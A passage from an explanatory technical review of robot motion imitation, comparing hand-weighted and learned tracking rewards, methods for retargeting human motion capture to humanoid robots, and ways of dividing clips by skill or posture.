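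To test how much the hand-set numbers matter, Zhang and colleagues trained policies with the weighted-sum reward on the LaFAN1 subset, using six settings. Equal weights of 0.2 and equal scales of 1 gave accurate positions but jittery movement. A setting with a centre-of-mass scale of 0.1 and a joint-velocity scale of 10 learned slowly and tracked badly on every measure. With a joint-velocity scale of 10, an error of one radian per second in a single joint can reduce the joint-velocity score almost to zero. The setting with a centre-of-mass scale of 75 became accurate only after much more training.

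The other three settings all worked well, and they have similar scales. Two of them have identical scales but different weights, with the centre-of-mass term given 0.45 of the total weight in one and 0.15 in the other. This suggests that the scales matter more than the weights, though six settings are too few to be sure. It also weakens the case against DeepMimic, since a designer who gets the scales roughly right seems to have some freedom in choosing the weights.

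Zhang and colleagues chose their default setting from this test and then used it for the single clips. The LaFAN1 subset leaves out movements that involve objects or terrain, but the Double Kong is a vault over boxes. The weighted sum therefore failed worst on the vault while using weights chosen on a different kind of movement. This supports the complaint that one setting doesn't suit every skill, but another setting might have produced the vault.

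### Running in place and standing still

On the Double Kong, the characters trained on the weighted sum tripped at the boxes and then ran in place. The clip includes running, so their limbs still matched some of the frames, and they received reward for the match even though they were no longer crossing the boxes.

The learned reward also failed on some clips. The character stood on the ground instead of doing the sideflip, and lay down and got up again instead of rolling. These failures were very consistent, so low variation between seeds doesn't show that a policy has learned the motion. On the roll, the learned reward's error varied by only 0.005 m between seeds. The weighted sum's varied by 0.132 m, more than its average error, probably because some runs rolled properly and others failed completely.

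On the sideflip, the weighted sum's error was 0.138 m, hardly better than the 0.145 m of a character that stood still, so its character may not have flipped either. In this case, average position error can't distinguish a slightly inaccurate flip from no flip, although anyone watching would see the difference.

All these failures occurred with pose-error termination switched off. Tracking systems normally use this rule to end an episode when the character's pose strays too far from the reference. Zhang and colleagues disabled it to compare both rewards with adversarial motion priors, which have no matching frame for measuring the error. They attribute the rule to DeepMimic, but the 2018 paper describes ending episodes only when the body touches the ground.

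This limits what we can conclude from the failures. A character that runs in place soon falls behind its reference motion, so the rule would probably have ended the episode and removed the reward for continuing. Peng (2025) presents most of the same comparison with the rule switched off in *MimicKit*, a software framework that includes both methods. He notes that the rule is on by default for both and generally makes tracking substantially more accurate and more consistent across runs.

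The failures show how much the reward depended on the cut-off rule. A reward that needs a cut-off to prevent running in place is only part of the specification, and somebody has to choose the cut-off's threshold. If the threshold is too tight, a policy may never get far enough into a difficult movement to learn it, and if it is too loose, the poor solutions come back.

Even with the default configuration, the learned reward isn't reliable on every body. *PFM-HR* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies for a humanoid robot with MimicKit's default settings, which should include pose-error termination. Plain ADD failed on the backflip and the Double Kong, two clips that Zhang and colleagues' humanoid had performed without that termination rule.

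Both clips became learnable when Gao and colleagues added another motion prior, pretrained on 60 million poses. This prior scores whether the robot's joints are changing together in ways that are common in the pose data. When the score is unusually low, the prior cuts the tracking reward by up to 39%. In their test, an earlier prior of the same general kind, from *Pose Distance Fields for Humanoid Robots* (2026), also made both clips learnable. The remedy for a failing tracking reward was thus more motion data, along with new settings that Gao and colleagues had to choose: the largest possible cut, the two percentiles between which it takes effect, and the amount of noise to add to a pose before scoring it.

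### The choices that remain in the learned version

For the humanoid, ADD replaces 24 numbers (five term weights, five scales and 14 joint weights) with one gradient-penalty coefficient, plus the settings for training a second network. When Zhang and colleagues moved to the EVAL robot, they left the coefficient at 1 and made only small changes to the learning rates, whereas DeepMimic needed retuning. This is the best evidence in the paper that ADD reduces the designer's work.

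The coefficient is still set by hand. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1 for a climbing clip and 1 for all the others. In experiments without recordings, they used 0.1 for a robot dog and 0.001 for a simple two-legged walker. They tested where to apply the penalty but not how sensitive the results are to its size, so readers can't tell how much tuning a new problem would require.

The choice of features also partly determines how much each error counts, as the weights did. In the weighted sum, the centre of mass has a weight of 0.15 no matter how few numbers describe it, whereas in ADD the root's position fills three entries in a list of well over a hundred. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this caused the poor results on running.

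Their explanation is plausible because the gradient penalty adds up the squares of the slopes. If the discriminator spreads a given total slope evenly over 100 entries, the penalty is only 3% of what it would be if the same total were spread evenly over three. The penalty therefore strongly favors mild responses to many errors and makes it hard for the discriminator to concentrate on position. Adding more joint features would reduce the influence of the root's position, even though the designer never set a weight for it. The musculoskeletal project mentioned earlier lists no velocities among its features, so its "unified" reward scores different things from the original.

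A weight does reappear when the character also has a task. Zhang and colleagues trained the humanoid to follow steering commands while imitating a walk or a run. They appended the errors in speed and direction to Δ, which should have let the discriminator balance imitation against steering, but they also multiplied those entries by 50, which is a hand-set weight on the task. Their policy followed the commands more accurately than one trained on the weighted sum, with an average velocity error of 0.27 m/s against 0.41 m/s when walking. They credit the automatic balancing, but they don't report what happens without the factor of 50.

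Another experiment used no recordings, which helps separate the effect of learned weighting from that of motion data. Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree Go1, a robot dog similar to the A1, on 12 objectives. One policy used a weighted reward based on that of Rudin and colleagues, which the team had tuned extensively for the Go1. The other used ADD, with target values for similar quantities in place of a reference frame. The ADD policy lifted its feet higher, took longer strides and moved more smoothly than the policy trained with the tuned reward, which jittered and took small, shuffling steps. The ADD policy followed linear speed commands slightly less well.

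So a better balance between hand-written terms can make a gait look more natural without any animal to copy. This weakens the inference from the German shepherd experiment that a natural gait must come from the data. But the designer had to supply the targets that a clip would otherwise have provided, including a body height of 0.3 m and limits on torque, joint speed and joint acceleration. Values below these limits count as zero error. If a limit is too high, the discriminator receives a zero even for excessive values below it, so it provides no correction for them.

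## One set of recordings, four conversions to the robot

A tracking reward takes its reference motion as given, but when a robot copies a person, that motion already depends partly on how a designer chose to retarget it. Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this step in *Retargeting Matters*. They converted 21 clips to the Unitree G1 humanoid in four ways and trained a separate policy on each of the 84 results, using the same reward throughout. The clips came from LaFAN1, the motion capture collection on which Zhang and colleagues also tested their learned reward.

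The clips last from 5 seconds to about two minutes and add up to roughly 13 minutes of walking, running, hopping, dancing and martial arts. The team left out crawling and other movements in which more than the feet touch the ground, except for one sequence with a cartwheel.

### How a human pose becomes a robot pose

One of the four converters, General Motion Retargeting (GMR), is the team's own. The user first matches parts of the robot to parts of the human skeleton, and can give each pair separate weights for position and orientation errors. The software then rotates the human body parts so that the two bodies line up in a neutral pose. The team sometimes also shifts a part by hand, which helps with faults such as turned-in toes.

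Next comes scaling. For each body part, GMR computes a target position from the recorded one:

target = (h / h_ref) × [s_part × (part − pelvis) + s_root × pelvis]

Here h is the performer's height and h_ref is the height that the designer assumed when choosing the factors. The factor s_part applies to one body part, and s_root applies to the pelvis's path through the room. Separate factors allow for a robot whose legs are short for its arms, but they can also make a planted foot slide. With h equal to h_ref, the foot's target works out as

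s_foot × foot + (s_root − s_foot) × pelvis

While a person's foot stands still, the pelvis travels over it. If s_foot and s_root are equal, the second term is zero and the target stands still too. If s_foot is 0.8 and s_root is 0.75, moving the pelvis 60 cm forwards moves the target 3 cm backwards. Araújo and colleagues trace most of the faults they found in other converters to how those converters scale the recording.

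The software then searches for the joint angles that minimise

sum of w_R × (orientation error)² + sum of w_p × (position error)²

within the range of each joint. It does this twice per frame. The first pass counts the positions of the hands and feet only, the second counts every matched part, and each pass has its own weights. The search starts from the solution for the previous frame. Sometimes the designer has to narrow a joint's range by hand to prevent movements that no human would make. Finally, GMR finds the lowest point that any part of the robot reaches during the clip and shifts the whole motion so that this point touches the floor.

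The sum above has the same terms as a tracking reward, so a designer who uses recordings to avoid weighting errors still has to choose weights one step earlier, when converting the recordings to the robot.

Of the other converters, PHC reshapes a standard human body model to fit the robot, then matches joint positions without accounting for which foot is on the ground. ProtoMotions scales positions separately along each axis of the room, so if the vertical and horizontal factors differ, a leg changes length as it swings up. Unitree has not published how it converted LaFAN1. PHC and ProtoMotions can't read the LaFAN1 files directly, so the team first fitted the recordings to a human body model, which may have made those two conversions less accurate.

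### One training recipe for all four

The team trained with the recipe from *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to work on any clip without tuning. Its reward adds four equally weighted tracking terms, for the position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity of selected body parts, and subtracts three penalties, for nearing joint limits, abrupt actions and contact between body parts. An episode ends when the trunk's height or tilt, or the height of a hand or foot, strays too far from the reference.

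The recipe restarts the robot more often from the seconds of a clip where it has recently failed. Policies for three long recordings succeeded within 10,000 training iterations with this method but were still failing after 30,000 without it.

Before comparing limbs, the recipe moves the reference horizontally and turns it to match the robot, but it keeps the reference's height. A robot that drifts across the floor can therefore still score well on its limbs, but this alignment doesn't correct a reference that is at the wrong height.

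Araújo and colleagues chose this recipe because it needs no reward tuning and because its designers developed it independently of the converters under study. The recipe is less independent of Unitree's data. Liao and colleagues had trained on Unitree's conversion of LaFAN1, and most of the clip lengths in the comparison match segments they had run on a real G1. Some of Unitree's good results may therefore come from settings that already suited its data.

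The comparison used three tests. The first was 100 runs per policy in the training simulator. The second was 4,096 runs there with randomly varied physical conditions. The third was 100 runs in a different simulator, MuJoCo, using the software that controls the real robot, with its delays and noisy estimates of the robot's position. The paper reports no runs on a physical robot.

### Where the conversions differed

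On 14 of the 21 motions, the choice of converter hardly mattered. Three had a success rate of 100% with every converter in every test, and another 11 stayed above 98%. These included a two-minute dance, a jump with a turn and a kung fu sequence. Success rates on the other seven varied more, and three of those motions show the main faults. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Motion and simulator | PHC | ProtoMotions | GMR | Unitree |
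|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance 1, training simulator | 0 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Dance 1, second simulator | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Run (stop and go), training simulator | 17 | 20 | 98 | 100 |
| Run (stop and go), second simulator | 74 | 26 | 100 | 100 |
| Dance 5, training simulator | 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Dance 5, second simulator | 100 | 100 | 51 | 100 |

In PHC's version of Dance 1 and Dance 2, the robot sinks through the floor, by 60 cm in one case. It sinks rather than floats partly because of how Araújo and colleagues corrected the height of the clips. PHC normally shifts a clip until its lowest point touches the floor, but on some clips that left the robot floating by 30 cm or more. They therefore shifted each clip by the average height of its lowest body part, which puts some frames under the floor whenever others are above it. In the clip that sinks by 60 cm, PHC's rule would have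 left the lowest body part 60 cm in the air on average. Neither shift could have fixed the clip, because its height error changed from frame to frame.

The 0% also doesn't mean that the robot couldn't dance. A run succeeds if the policy reaches the end of the clip while keeping the trunk's height and orientation within a threshold of the reference. Because the reference sinks into the floor, a robot that danced well on the floor would be up to 60 cm too high at the worst moments and would fail.

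In ProtoMotions' version of the run, the legs pass through each other. The tracking terms reward the policy for putting both legs in the same place, while the contact penalty and the simulated physics push them apart. The paper does not explain PHC's 17% on the same clip.

GMR's fault was in Dance 5, where the waist angle jumps suddenly within a 10-second stretch. The team attribute the jumps to the search for joint angles and say that some motions may need their own weights. The fault lowered the success rate by only 4 percentage points in the training simulator, but the policy failed about half the time in the second simulator, so testing only in the training simulator would have mostly hidden the problem.

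The choice of a clip's starting frame had effects just as large. Every test begins with the robot in its default pose, but a clip may begin with the performer in mid-movement. On a 12-second turn in the second simulator, policies that started from the clip's first frame succeeded in 14% of runs with PHC's data, 47% with data from Unitree's, the best converter overall, 86% with ProtoMotions' and 100% with GMR's. When they started from frame 49, all four reached at least 99%. On a short walk, GMR's success rate rose from 64% to 100% when the clip started seven frames later.

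A robot succeeds in these tests by following the converted reference, even if that differs from the original recording. A converter that turned every clip into standing still would probably score 100%. To guard against this, 20 people were shown 5-second clips of the human motion beside two conversions, one by GMR and one by another method, and were asked which was closer. They judged GMR more faithful than PHC and ProtoMotions, and Unitree's version more faithful than GMR's, though they found those two harder to tell apart. The conversions that were tracked better therefore did not get their higher scores by making the movement easier.

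Two later papers report further gains from cleaner references. In *Kinodynamic Motion Retargeting for Humanoid Locomotion via Multi-Contact Whole-Body Trajectory Optimization* (2026), policies trained with the same reward learned faster and tracked more accurately than with GMR's references. *Make Tracking Easy* (2026) reports longer training episodes and higher rewards than with GMR. Both results have the same limitation as the success rates. A policy's training reward, like the tracking error in the kinodynamic paper, measures how well the policy matches its own reference, and a smoother reference is easier to match whether or not it is closer to the person's recorded motion.

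### Can a better reward make up for a bad reference?

Araújo and colleagues hypothesized that policies would overcome most retargeting faults with enough reward engineering and random variation during training, but that the quality of the conversion would matter a great deal without that engineering. Their experiment tests only the second part of the hypothesis and supports it.

For the first part, they point to earlier projects that trained policies on badly flawed references but needed extensive trial and error to get them working on real robots. The 14 easy motions add some indirect support, since an untuned reward with three penalties was enough despite any faults in those references. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by tuning the reward on PHC's version of the run until the robot completed it and counting the settings that had to change.

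If the hypothesis is right, repairing the data and repairing the reward are interchangeable, and a designer can choose whichever is more convenient. Some data repair itself uses a reward. *ReLoco* (2026) cleans GMR's output by having a policy track it in simulation, with several of the same penalties as the final policy.

However, a reward can only compensate for a bad reference by letting the robot depart from it. This works well for crossed legs, because a legal pose is close by and a contact penalty is enough to find it. It doesn't work where the conversion has lost information. *PHUMA* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) reports that GMR's scaling handles performers of unusual height badly. A short performer produces targets so low that the robot crouches while the person stands upright, and a tall performer produces targets beyond the robot's reach, so its knees lock and its feet leave the floor.

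A tracking reward compares the robot with the crouching reference, so it can't reflect that the performer was standing. Someone could add a reward term for trunk height, but they would be specifying by hand what the recording was supposed to supply. Repairing the conversion keeps that information, so the two repairs aren't interchangeable when the conversion loses information.

### When a reference is good enough

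PHUMA is a 73-hour collection of motions for humanoid robots that Lee and colleagues assembled from motion capture and internet video. To find out which retargeting faults matter, they converted the same motions in six ways and trained a policy on each version, again with the same reward each time. The first column below gives the share of frames in which the robot's pose stays close to the human's (joints within 10 cm, limbs within 10 degrees). The second gives the share in which a foot in contact with the ground is no more than 1 cm below it. The third gives the policy's success rate on held-out motions, with a tolerance of 15 cm.

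| Conversion for the G1 | Faithful pose | Feet not sunk | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic joint-angle solver | 27.6% | 47.8% | 70.5% |
| GMR | 56.3% | 100.0% | 84.0% |
| Human model reshaped to fit the robot | 94.8% | 14.9% | 89.1% |
| The same, with a joint-limit term | 94.9% | 14.8% | 87.0% |
| The same, with a floor-contact term added | 94.9% | 97.2% | 90.0% |
| The same, with an anti-sliding term added | 94.8% | 96.8% | 89.9% |

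Success rose steeply as fidelity improved, then stopped rising. The reshaped model's feet were below the floor in 85% of the frames checked, yet correcting nearly all of those frames raised success by only about one percentage point. Lee and colleagues conclude that once a reference is faithful enough, removing its other faults yields diminishing returns. This means people who rely on recordings don't need a perfect conversion.

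This can be consistent with the failure of Dance 1, because the effect depends on the size of the error. If the reference's foot is 2 cm under the floor, the policy keeps its own foot on the surface and loses very little reward. At 60 cm, the difference is likely to end the episode.

The same paper also contains evidence against the conclusion, because the returns had not diminished on the H1-2, another Unitree humanoid. On that robot, the reshaped model was just as faithful (93.9% of frames) but stayed within the joint limits in only 15.3% of them. Adding the three physical terms left fidelity unchanged and raised success from 54.4% to 64.3%, in an experiment with policies trained on a different motion capture collection.

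Lee and colleagues also removed one term at a time from their full method on the G1. Removing the floor-contact term lowered success the most, from 94.6% to 90.5%. That drop is harder to interpret because fidelity also fell slightly, and because without the term, feet sank into the floor in the training motions but never in the test motions, which came from GMR.

How faithful a conversion must be therefore depends on the robot, and a designer finds the threshold by training policies. The method also uses hand-set weights for its physical terms, and before conversion the team discard any clip that breaks one of several hand-set limits, such as a minimum pelvis height of 0.6 metres. With the same converter, these filters raised success from 50.6% to 87.0%, a bigger gain than any change of converter in the table.

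### Physics inside the conversion

*ReActor* (Müller, Serifi and colleagues, 2026) converts the recordings in a simulator. A user picks pairs of matching body parts, such as the person's left foot and the robot's. A policy then learns to make a simulated robot follow the scaled human motion. As it learns, the software adjusts the offsets between paired parts and the height of each clip to reduce the remaining error. The output is the simulated robot's own movement, so its legs don't pass through each other or its feet through the floor.

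This removes the hand-set scale factors, and the references are easier to track. Müller and colleagues at Disney Research trained policies for the G1 on a large filtered motion capture collection. The success rate was 89.9% with references from GMR, 95.5% with those from OmniRetarget, another converter, and 97.5% with those from ReActor. The average error in joint angles fell from 9.8 degrees with GMR to 4.2 with ReActor. A five-second run counted as a success if the robot stayed within 1 metre and 45 degrees of its reference, which is a loose standard.

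The conversion now has its own reward with 14 weighted terms, two of which penalise an imaginary force and torque on the robot's trunk. Müller and colleagues allow this force and torque because the robot could not otherwise perform some human movements, such as a handstand if it has no hands. The weight on this penalty is the most sensitive setting in the method. A high weight makes the conversion more realistic but causes it to fail on difficult motions, while a low weight lets it succeed by physically implausible means.

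When Müller and colleagues converted human motion to ANYmal, a four-legged robot, the policy in one example stopped following the motion because it could keep more reward by not using the external force. The reward was therefore misspecified in the tool that prepares the data. They say that a bigger difference between the two bodies calls for more careful reward tuning, which is the work that recordings were meant to avoid.

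Better physics can't resolve every ambiguity in the conversion either. If a recording shows someone climbing stairs but the simulator contains none, the robot could climb through empty air, helped by the external force, or the conversion could bring the motion down to the floor. Müller and colleagues call the problem ill-posed, and the right answer depends on what the designer wants the clip for.

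Müller and colleagues also got different results from GMR than Lee and colleagues did. Müller's team found some part of the G1 more than 1 cm below the floor in 53% of frames, while Lee's team found no sunken feet and a great deal of floating. Müller and colleagues say GMR applies no height correction during retargeting, but Araújo and colleagues describe height correction as its last step. Müller's and Lee's teams probably handled that step differently. A paper that names only its converter therefore doesn't fully specify its reference motions.

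### Watching the reference before training

A person can replay the reference before training and see all three faults that Araújo and colleagues identified. A velocity reward can't be checked this way, because it is a formula that ranks movements, and nobody knows which movement ranks highest until a learning algorithm has searched for it. This is why the robot that dived onto its head was a surprise. Moving the specification into data could therefore be an improvement even if just as many choices remained, because designers would find their errors sooner and with less work.

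Software can do much of this checking. Detecting sunken feet or crossed legs takes only geometry. In *Fast Motion Retargeting Pipeline for Scalable Humanoid Robot Learning*, Marew, Park and colleagues (2026) add a controller that tries to follow converted clips in a physics simulation, within the robot's motor limits, and they exclude clips that it cannot follow. Their converter also makes it faster to redo a faulty conversion. With a single process it handles 677 frames a second, against 48 for GMR, so converting the 100 million frames used to train SONIC would take under two days instead of about 24.

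But researchers don't always find the faults in this order. Araújo and colleagues trained policies on the references first, then attributed low success rates to faults in them. They had corrected for the floating in PHC's clips, but still trained policies on dances in which the robot sank through the floor. Their own converter produced the waist jumps.

Watching a replay is also a poor way to judge which faults will do harm. Feet slightly below the floor in most frames look bad but barely harmed Lee and colleagues' policies for the G1. The clip of the 12-second turn could look flawless, because the problem was the gap between its first pose and the robot's default pose. A replay also shows no forces, so a viewer can't tell whether a movement needs more torque than the motors can produce.

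A reward can be checked to some extent before training. The scripted controllers in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, one hopping backwards and one rocking in place, exposed faulty rewards without any learning. But someone had to think of those movements first, whereas a robot sunk to its knees in the floor is obvious even to a viewer who isn't looking for that fault.

The advantage of recordings holds for large faults in clips that someone watches, and is smallest for faults that look like ordinary human movement. A robot that crouches because the performer was short looks as if it is copying someone who crouched, and only a comparison with the original recording would reveal the mistake. A policy trained on that clip could have a 100% success rate, because the test would compare its motion with the crouching clip.

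## A humanoid that must stand, walk, run and get up: choosing and dividing the clips

Even a designer who converts every clip perfectly still has to decide which clips the robot should resemble at each moment. This choice hardly mattered for the robot dog, because all its clips showed a dog moving on its feet. It matters for a humanoid that has to get up after a fall. Lying face down with one arm braced against the floor is a normal posture in a recording of someone getting up, but a robot in that posture has failed if its command is to walk.

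Two recent systems deal with this by dividing the clips. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy for the Unitree G1 to walk, run and recover from falls, using only three clips. *ReLoco* does the same with a larger library for the Tiangong 3.0, a 1.70-metre, 64.5-kilogram humanoid. In both systems, a rule based on the robot's posture selects which clips apply during training, and the finished policy runs without it.

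### Why one discriminator gives ambiguous guidance

In the original method, Peng and colleagues gave the discriminator no information about the command so that they could use one dataset for several tasks without labelling the clips. The style reward therefore measures whether a movement occurs somewhere in the dataset, not whether it is the right movement now. If walking and getting up share one dataset, a robot that rolls on the floor when it should be walking still earns style reward.

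DeepMimic prevented this by ending the episode when the torso or head touched the ground. A policy that has to learn to get up can't train under that rule, so the designer needs another way to discourage lying down.

### Clip frequency as a weight

Mixing clips also causes trouble when every movement in the dataset is acceptable. Suppose 90% of a dataset shows walking straight ahead and 10% shows turning, while the robot's commands ask it to turn half the time. Assume that the policy performs both movements perfectly and that they have no short stretches of movement in common. With an ideal discriminator, the formulas from the robot dog's training reduce to

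style reward = 1 − [q / (p + q)]²

where p is a movement's share of the data and q is its share of the policy's behaviour.

| Share of time the policy turns | Reward for a step straight ahead | Reward for a turning step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.72 | 1.00 (if one occurred) | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.59 |

The average is highest when the robot turns 10% of the time, so matching the dataset would mean ignoring four out of every five commands to turn. The task reward favours turning, but may not be large enough to prevent this. With the robot dog's weights of 0.65 for style and 0.35 for the task, a perfect turn earns 0.37 less weighted style reward than walking straight on. Even if the turn raised the task reward from 0 to 1, it would add only 0.35 after weighting.

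If the designer included nine copies of each turning clip, turning would make up half the data and both movements would earn 0.75. The number of copies is therefore a weight on turning, though it is in the dataset and not the reward formula. The right number depends on how often the robot is commanded to turn, which the designer also chooses.

The top row of the table helps explain mode collapse, in which a policy reproduces only part of the dataset. A policy that never turns loses just 0.03 of its average style reward. A turn would earn the full reward of 1 only if it looked like a recorded turn, which a policy that has never turned is unlikely to produce by chance. *Learning Multi-Skill Legged Locomotion Using Conditional Adversarial Motion Priors* (2025) describes this problem for robots that learn several skills at once, and proposes a skill label as an extra input.

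Real walking and turning overlap, and the gradient penalty blurs the discriminator's scores, so the effect in practice should be milder than in the example. Mo and colleagues measured it by training a simulated humanoid to reach a target and repeating only the walking clips in its dataset. With a plain style reward, the task return fell from 408 to 382 when each walking clip appeared five times, and to 361 when each appeared twenty or a hundred times. So clip frequency acts as a weight, but a designer can apparently get it badly wrong and lose only about a ninth of the return on this task. The return doesn't show whether the humanoid's gait changed.

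### A discriminator for each commanded skill

The oldest remedy is to label the clips by skill. *Advanced Skills through Multiple Adversarial Motion Priors in Reinforcement Learning* (Vollenweider, Bjelonic and colleagues, 2022) gave each skill its own dataset and discriminator. The operator's command specifies the skill, and only that skill's discriminator supplies the style reward. The robot has four legs with wheels on the ends. It learned to walk from recordings of another policy, to duck under a table from a computed trajectory, and to stand on its hind legs from six hand-written reward terms, without recordings.

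With hand-written reward terms, the robot could sit back down in simulation, but on the real robot the impact exceeded the safe torque at the knees. The team reversed a recording of the robot standing up and used it as the reference motion instead of tuning those terms. The robot then squatted before tipping forward, which softened the landing. They still had to switch off the task reward for a fixed time after the command, because rewarding a level body made the robot rush the movement.

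One policy trained on all three skills eventually did about as well as policies trained on one skill each, so dividing the clips works. It may not be necessary, though, because the team did not compare it with a single discriminator trained on the mixed data.

Ye, Ruan and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *SkillX*, for a humanoid that plays football. The Noetix E1 robot learned to trap, dribble and shoot, with a discriminator for each skill. In simulation, the full system completed a dribble followed by a shot in 88.0% of trials. It completed a longer sequence, in which it trapped the ball, dribbled through three points and shot, in 81.7%. With one discriminator for all the clips, the rates fell to 79.5% and 79.3%.

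Each figure comes from 1,000 trials, so chance variation between trials could explain the drop on the long sequence but not the drop on the short one. Ye and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so we don't know how much the results vary from one run to another. They also compare their system with a standard adversarial motion prior, which completed the long sequence in only 27.4% of trials. That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of dividing the clips, because the standard version also lacks several other parts of *SkillX*.

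Because the clips are divided by skill, no dataset shows how to change from one skill to another, and Ye and colleagues exclude any stretch of the policy's movement that spans a change of command when they train the discriminators. To deal with this gap, their training schedule begins with long periods of a single skill and gradually adds faster switching. Without the schedule, success on the long sequence fell from 81.7% to 30.4%, a far bigger drop than merging the discriminators caused.

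A skill label can also fail to help. Ye and colleagues tried a version of the label-based method from 2025, which kept one style discriminator and rewarded the policy for movements that a second network could match to the commanded skill. The resulting policy never completed the long sequence. But they implemented this rival method themselves, so better tuning might have improved the result.

### A gate based on posture

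Unlike dribbling, falling isn't something an operator commands, so Lu et al. and *ReLoco* use a gate, a rule that uses the robot's state to choose the relevant clips.

Lu and colleagues train one discriminator on a clip of someone falling and getting up, and another on a walking clip and a running clip. The gate measures how far the body has tilted. Let g be the vertical component of gravity as measured in the robot's own frame, so that g is −1 when the robot stands upright. The recovery discriminator applies when

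|g + 1| > 0.6

and the walking and running discriminator applies otherwise. That second discriminator also receives v, the commanded forward speed divided by the maximum speed. Each reference comes from the running clip with probability v and from the walking clip with probability 1 − v.

This removes the need to balance the numbers of walking and running frames, since the command sets the mixture. But the formula for the mixture is also a choice about how the robot should move. At half the maximum speed, half the references show walking and half show running, whether or not a person would run at that speed. A command to stand still has a speed of zero, so every reference comes from the walking clip.

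The gate is also easy to get wrong. Lu and colleagues state that a threshold of 0.6 corresponds to a tilt of about 37 degrees. But g equals minus the cosine of the tilt, so the formula switches at about 66 degrees, and switching at 37 degrees would need a threshold of 0.2. If the code follows the formula, a robot tilted by 50 degrees, and probably falling, earns style reward for resembling someone walking or running. This may do little harm, because they report that the robot spends little time near the boundary.

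Running the policy, the real G1 got up from its front and its back, then walked and ran. It followed forward commands of up to 3 m/s in a fast mode that the operator switches on. This is good evidence that the gait doesn't exploit the simulator, but the paper reports no success rates and no comparison with a single discriminator. Lu and colleagues suggest that separating the clips can matter more than their variety, but their experiment doesn't test this.

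### The states that no clip covers

*ReLoco* treats the robot as upright when its torso is at least 0.9 metres above the ground and tilted by less than about 46 degrees, and as recovering otherwise. This classification determines which clips are used and part of the task reward. An upright robot is rewarded for following its velocity command, and a recovering one for raising its torso towards 1.26 metres.

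Under this rule, a robot with its torso below 0.9 metres should be getting up. That is sensible for a robot that only walks, runs and recovers, but not for one that must also duck under a table, because the reward would treat a deep enough duck as a fall. Posture alone can't distinguish ducking from collapsing into the same position. Vollenweider and colleagues avoided this problem by making ducking a commanded skill.

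The gate removes one hand-set choice, which is how many copies of the get-up clips to include. *ReLoco* draws each reference from the clips that match the policy's current state, so the balance between walking and getting up in the references follows the balance in the policy's own training. Within the walking and running clips, motions that appear more often still get more weight.

Another rule switches off the style reward when the robot is upright and its command is small, so standing still depends entirely on the task reward. The designers chose a default angle for every joint and penalised the standing robot for deviating from it. The task reward also gets full weight in this state, compared with half when the style reward is on. The paper doesn't explain the rule, but rewarding the robot for resembling a walking person would presumably make it shuffle when it should stand still.

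*ReLoco* specifies running and getting up partly with recordings, but it specifies standing still by hand, and a working humanoid may stand still more than it does anything else. A fault in how it stands would be hard to recognise as a gap in the motion data, because a robot in a slightly stiff default pose looks normal.

### What the division changed in *ReLoco*

The team trained four versions in simulation. "Divided" in the table means the gate selects the clips and the discriminator receives the resulting label. The final version also has a separate output for each label.

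| Training | Velocity error (m/s) | Gets up | Resumes its command after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.07 | 0% | 8% |
| Style reward, clips pooled | 0.86 | 95% | 92% |
| Style reward, clips divided, one output | 0.15 | 90% | 93% |
| Style reward, clips divided, two outputs | 0.13 | 97% | 97% |

Pooling the clips barely affected getting up, but it ruined velocity tracking. This supports the claim that a shared discriminator gives poor guidance, although it harmed walking rather than recovery. The team trained each version only once, so the smaller differences between the two divided versions could be due to chance.

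The pooled result is also odd. After a fall, the pooled version resumed its command in 92% of trials, which required keeping its velocity error within 0.3 m/s for five seconds, yet its error averaged 0.86 m/s in undisturbed movement. Slower commands in the test after a fall could explain the difference, but the paper doesn't address it.

With the task reward alone, the robot followed its commands best but never got up. Just two hand-written terms applied only to a fallen robot, one for the height of its torso and one limiting its upward speed, so this was a weak attempt at specifying recovery by hand. HoST, a controller that learned to stand up without scripted motions, is a stronger attempt. When the same robot was released in random positions on the ground, it got up in 99.9% of trials with HoST and 98.3% with *ReLoco*. HoST was also faster, at 1.57 seconds against 2.02, but it used 10.7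 kilojoules of mechanical work against 3.1. So the get-up clips weren't needed for getting up. They may have contributed to *ReLoco*'s gentler movement, although the two controllers differ in many other ways.

The same test shows that a clip's coverage depends heavily on how training uses it. A policy trained to track a single get-up recording succeeded every time from poses in that recording, but only 49.7% of the time from random positions. The style reward doesn't tie the policy to a particular frame, so the policy can also train from positions that no recording contains.

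The team kicked the real Tiangong robot 47 times while it stood. It stayed up five times, and eight kicks triggered a hardware cut-off. The other 34 times, it fell and got up again.

### Learning which clips suit the command

Mo and colleagues replace the hand-written gate with a learned measure of relevance. Their method weights each clip according to the current command, and the weight sets how strongly the clip influences a correction to the discriminator's score. A movement counts as relevant to a command if it earned the policy more reward than expected. By the end of training, the method gave the most weight to long walking clips when the target was near and to fast running clips when it was far, although nobody had labelled the clips.

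The method raised the task return on all five simulated tasks and was less sensitive to how often each clip appeared in the data. With a hundred copies of each walking clip, its return fell by 2.8%, compared with 11.5% for the plain style reward. But the relevance weights don't explain all of the improvement. In a football dribbling task, the return rose from 319 to 456 with the full method, and to 441 when the correction took the command into account but weighted every clip equally. In a ball-dodging task, equal weights hardly helped.

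Choosing clips this way also has a drawback, because the task reward helps select the clips that are supposed to correct its errors. A task reward that favoured hurrying would tend to favour the running clips too. The policy would still have to resemble recorded movement, so a vibrating gait should still score poorly, but a natural gait that doesn't suit the situation could become more likely. Mo and colleagues did not measure the quality of the movement, and they point out that their method can't supply a behaviour missing from the dataset.

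### Is sorting clips easier than tuning penalties?

For a small number of skills, mistakes are probably easier to find and fix in the clips and the gate than in a reward. Lu and colleagues used three clips from LaFAN1 and give the file names, so anyone can watch them. The gate's threshold corresponds to an angle, so a reader can find the discrepancy between 37 and 66 degrees with a calculator. Reversing a recording was also a quicker way to get a gentle sit-down than another round of tuning.

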